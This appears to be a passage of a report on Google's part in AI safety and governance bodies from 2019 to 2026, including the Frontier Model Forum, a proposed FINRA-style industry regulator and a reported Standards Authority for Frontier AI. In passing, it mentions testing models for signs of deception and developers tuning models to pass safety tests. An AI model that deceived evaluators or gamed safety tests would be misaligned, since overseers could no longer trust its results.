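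Other organisations score companies by name. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, with companies especially secretive about training data, computing power and the use and effects of their models. The researchers had added new indicators and companies, which may explain part of the fall. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) placed Google DeepMind in the top three with Anthropic and OpenAI, though those two led in all six areas it graded. Google's own *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (2026) describes safeguards from early research to monitoring and repair after launch. Those stages resemble PAI's, but most large AI companies now organise their safety work similarly, so the resemblance is not good evidence that Google follows PAI's guidance.

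### AI agents and the progress hub

In 2025, PAI moved on to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks, such as using software or making purchases, with limited supervision. Its timeline lists three pieces of work on agents that year, covering real-time failure detection, global governance and preparation for agent governance. The timeline does not credit individual companies, and there is no clear evidence that Google took part.

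PAI will next try to track commitments through the Global AI Progress Hub, with its yearly assessment of the field. PAI announced both on 6 July 2026, during a United Nations meeting on AI governance. Finlay said that responsible AI lacks "proof" rather than principles. PAI also wants the hub to show how AI affects jobs and human wellbeing.

Google has not publicly announced a contribution. Partnership on AI (2026) named BBC StoryWorks and a project at New America, a US think tank, as early contributors "among others". The hub will not open to the public until spring 2027, so Google may have submitted something that outsiders cannot yet see. PAI also says that partners are helping to pay for the work, but does not name them. If Google is one of them, it is helping to fund an assessment of a field in which it is one of the largest companies.

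## Google in other AI ethics, safety and standards bodies, 2019 to 2026

Google has also sought outside advice on AI away from PAI. Its own attempt at an external ethics body lasted nine days.

### The advisory council of 2019

On 26 March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). Its eight members were to discuss hard cases under Google's 2018 AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, wrote in the announcement that the council would meet four times that year and that Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions.

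The members were the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the computer scientists Joanna Bryson and De Kai, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former US diplomat William Burns, Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Acquisti turned down the seat within days. On 1 April a group of Google employees published an open letter asking the company to remove James, whom they described as anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant. More than 2,000 employees signed it. Google closed the council on 4 April, telling the news site Vox that ATEAC "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

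The council never met, so nobody knows whether Google would have taken its advice. Under Walker's plan, it couldn't have stopped a product. Its closure mostly shows how little protection an advisory body has when the company it advises can abolish it. Google can leave the bodies it shares with other companies, but it can't close them.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Google founded the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in July 2023. Only companies that develop and deploy frontier models can join, and they must show a commitment to safety and take part in joint work. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Universities and charities can work with the Forum or receive grants but, unlike at PAI, they can't be members. This restriction probably makes it easier for companies to discuss dangerous details, such as how to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon,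 but it also leaves out the people most likely to object to the companies' decisions.

In October 2023 the Forum announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million to pay independent researchers, especially those developing ways to test frontier models. The money came from the four founding companies and from philanthropists, including Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The fund is only slightly larger than PAI's revenue for 2024. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until the institute closed in 2025. The Forum then took over, so the companies' own association now manages grants for research that may find fault with their models.

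In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. For example, a company that finds a way around its own model's safeguards can warn the others before someone tries it on their models. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much Google contributes. That year the Forum also published technical reports advising members on setting risk thresholds, testing capabilities, reducing risks and using outside assessors.

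Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that trained their models on the outputs of American models. Sharing this information may improve security, since a copied model can lack the original's safeguards, but it also protects the companies' businesses.

### MLCommons and the Coalition for Secure AI

MLCommons, an engineering consortium that measures AI systems, was founded in 2020. It grew out of speed tests that Google helped create, and Peter Mattson, a Google engineer, has been its president. When MLCommons began work on safety tests in 2023, Google offered technical staff, data for detecting bias in several languages, and money for a testing platform. The resulting benchmark, AILuminate, came out in December 2024. It gives a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including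 violent crime and child sexual exploitation, and grades the answers from "poor" to "excellent". Google's Gemma 2 received "very good" in the first round. These grades let outsiders compare how products answer prompts, but they are little evidence of how developers behave.

Google also co-founded the Coalition for Secure AI in July 2024, with companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The coalition writes open guidance, which members don't have to follow, and tools for protecting AI systems from attack. Google's main contribution has been its Secure AI Framework, a set of security practices it published in 2023. In 2025 Google gave the coalition the framework's risk map, which links particular threats to the controls that reduce them.

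### Google proposes an industry regulator

None of these bodies can punish Google for unsafe conduct. In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed one that might be able to: a self-regulatory organisation, which is an industry-run body that sets rules for its members and may enforce them. A federal agency would oversee it. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, presented the idea as a middle way between over-regulation and no regulation.

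Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, a model might count as frontier if its training took at least 10^26 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A test of what the model could do would later replace that threshold. The board would include independent directors and industry representatives.

Before releasing a substantially new model, a company would declare to the regulator that it had followed its own published safety framework. Independent auditors would check this once a year. The company could respond to their findings and plan corrections before they finalised the report, which would go to the regulator in confidence. Google said this confidentiality was needed to protect security findings and intellectual property. Auditors would therefore assess Google against its own rules at first, and against common standards later.

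Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a more ambitious version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He called for a standards body to test the models themselves for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. The body would at first design its tests with the companies, but would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not tune their models to pass.

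Companies would at first volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release". That wording sets no minimum, so a company could presumably submit a model a few days before launch. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis told Axios that the body should ideally be operating by the end of the year, and that the heads of the other main laboratories broadly agreed (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

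### How FINRA makes brokers comply

Google and Hassabis both cited the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers. It is a private organisation, but US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA's staff inspect members' records and investigate suspected violations. They can settle a case or bring it before a hearing panel. The panel can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and expulsion generally ends the firm's business with the public.

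The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA and can change its rules. A firm that loses a FINRA case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. The public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm.

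If Google released a Gemini model without running a required safety test, a regulator with FINRA's powers could investigate, demand a remedy and impose a penalty. Google could appeal. It could resign from a voluntary body to avoid the case, but not from this one, because it would need to be a member to sell the model.

Even with these powers, FINRA has a mixed record. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

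### The plan loses its government overseer

The federal version initially looked promising. Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the SEC would have overseen the new body.

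By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body among themselves. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported the talks on 13 September, citing people familiar with them. Two days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the three had been in contact for several weeks. Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions for Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

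The other details come from anonymous sources. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarised further reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody had specified what the body could do if a company broke its standards.

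The same reporting suggests that the companies wanted federal oversight but did not get it because a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. This is plausible, since Google had argued publicly for oversight in June. Without that oversight, however, the body Google was reportedly building differs from the kind it describes in its public case for self-regulation. In its white paper, Google defended organisations like FINRA because they write binding rules under the "ultimate veto" of a government agency.

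By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Standards Authority had launched, and Google had not published rules or a membership agreement for it.

### Should AI companies regulate one another?

The best argument for self-regulation is expertise. A regulator needs people who understand frontier models, and Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, far more than Congress allows for civil servants. An industry body could pay such salaries and update its tests faster than an agency could. Thomas also expects companies to want their rivals inspected. This seems reasonable when a rule costs one company more than another, but less so when it is expensive for all of them.

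There was also a political argument for a voluntary, industry-funded body, which Kahn thought might be the most that the Trump administration would accept. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's idea. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also saw merit in it, although he generally opposes technology regulation.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but told Kahn's readers that it lacked both a precise plan for becoming mandatory and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Hassabis had described a path to mandatory testing, but the Standards Authority could not follow it without government backing, because a private association has no power to keep a model off the US market.

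Thomas proposed the FINRA model for AI in April, before Google did, and still considers enforcement the least developed part of the plans. Thomas would have the supervising agency approve the rules, hear appeals and step in when the industry body failed to act. Without a supervisor, most of these safeguards disappear. The companies could still agree by contract to accept fines or publish failures, and government buyers or insurers could insist on certification. That could give a private body real influence, but only if its members gave up some control in advance.

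Other companies worry about being subject to the body's rules. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and asked who would write the rules and whose interests they would protect. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised Trump against the idea. Both men have their own interests because they run competing companies, but Gomez's question is still a good one. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which should spare most start-ups, but the body itself would decide where the frontier begins, and without a supervisor the three incumbents could set that threshold to suit themselves.

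Competition law is another difficulty because it restricts agreements between rivals. Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an exemption to work on safety with Google and Anthropic. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff nevertheless proposed a narrow one, covering information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Sharing a warning about a security flaw is unlikely to worry a competition authority much, but an agreement to delay new products, like the slowdown Hassabis suggested, would be much more open to challenge.

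### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Google signed a new set of promises on 29 September, five days after the report about the Standards Authority. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the other signatories as Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that the plan includes oversight by company boards.

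The accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its message as "police yourselves". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), by Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, was more favourable. It called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but noted that it left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The accord commits more companies than the Standards Authority reportedly would, including Meta, whose chief executive had reportedly opposed that body.

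Six weeks later, Google did not sign a similar international pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither did Meta, the US or China. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it on 9 November. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The pledge had no deadlines or common limits on risk.

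Google's reason for not signing in Paris is unknown. It probably did not object to voluntary pledges in general, since it signed the White House accord. Signing in Paris would also have publicly committed Google to sharing incident alerts, but the terms are so loose that it is hard to say what the company would have had to change.

### An older body that does check Google

Google belongs to the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which uses outside assessors to review its member companies. Google co-founded it in 2008 with Microsoft, Yahoo, human rights groups, academics and investors. GNI's principles cover what companies should do when governments ask them to censor material or hand over users' data. Its assessment method is useful for comparison, although the principles were not written for AI safety.

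Every few years, each member company chooses an assessor from those GNI has approved. The assessor examines the company's procedures and a selection of real cases, such as a government's demand for a user's data. GNI's board, which includes companies and the other groups, then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the principles and improving over time. If the company is not, the board can ask for corrections and ultimately end its membership.

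This is a more serious check than anything PAI or the Frontier Model Forum requires, but assessors' full reports are confidential, and companies can withhold material for legal reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left GNI in 2013 after disclosures about US government surveillance, because it no longer believed that companies were free to tell fellow members what they were doing. In the 2018–2019 round, the board reviewed 11 companies, including Google, and passed them all. They may all have deserved to pass, but outsiders could judge this only from GNI's summaries.

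Google's participation in GNI shows that it will accept scheduled outside assessments that no law requires. But the test it agreed to is good faith, which is much easier to meet than a fixed safety standard.

### The main bodies compared

| Body | Who belongs | What members must do | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Companies, charities, universities and media groups | Companies pay a yearly contribution; some projects add duties, such as a case study | Nobody audits members' conduct | No stated penalty for ignoring its advice |
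| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier AI developers | Show a commitment to safety and join in shared work | No published checks on members' conduct | No published penalty |
| MLCommons | Companies, universities and others | Nothing specific on safety | MLCommons grades models | A poor public grade |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Mainly technology companies | Contribute to shared work; its guidance is optional | Nobody audits members' security | No penalty for ignoring guidance |
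| Global Network Initiative | Companies, rights groups, academics and investors | Follow its principles on privacy and free expression | Approved assessors, then its board | Corrections, then possible loss of membership |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (reported plan) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Meet standards on model testing and incident reports | Outside auditors it certifies | Not yet set out |
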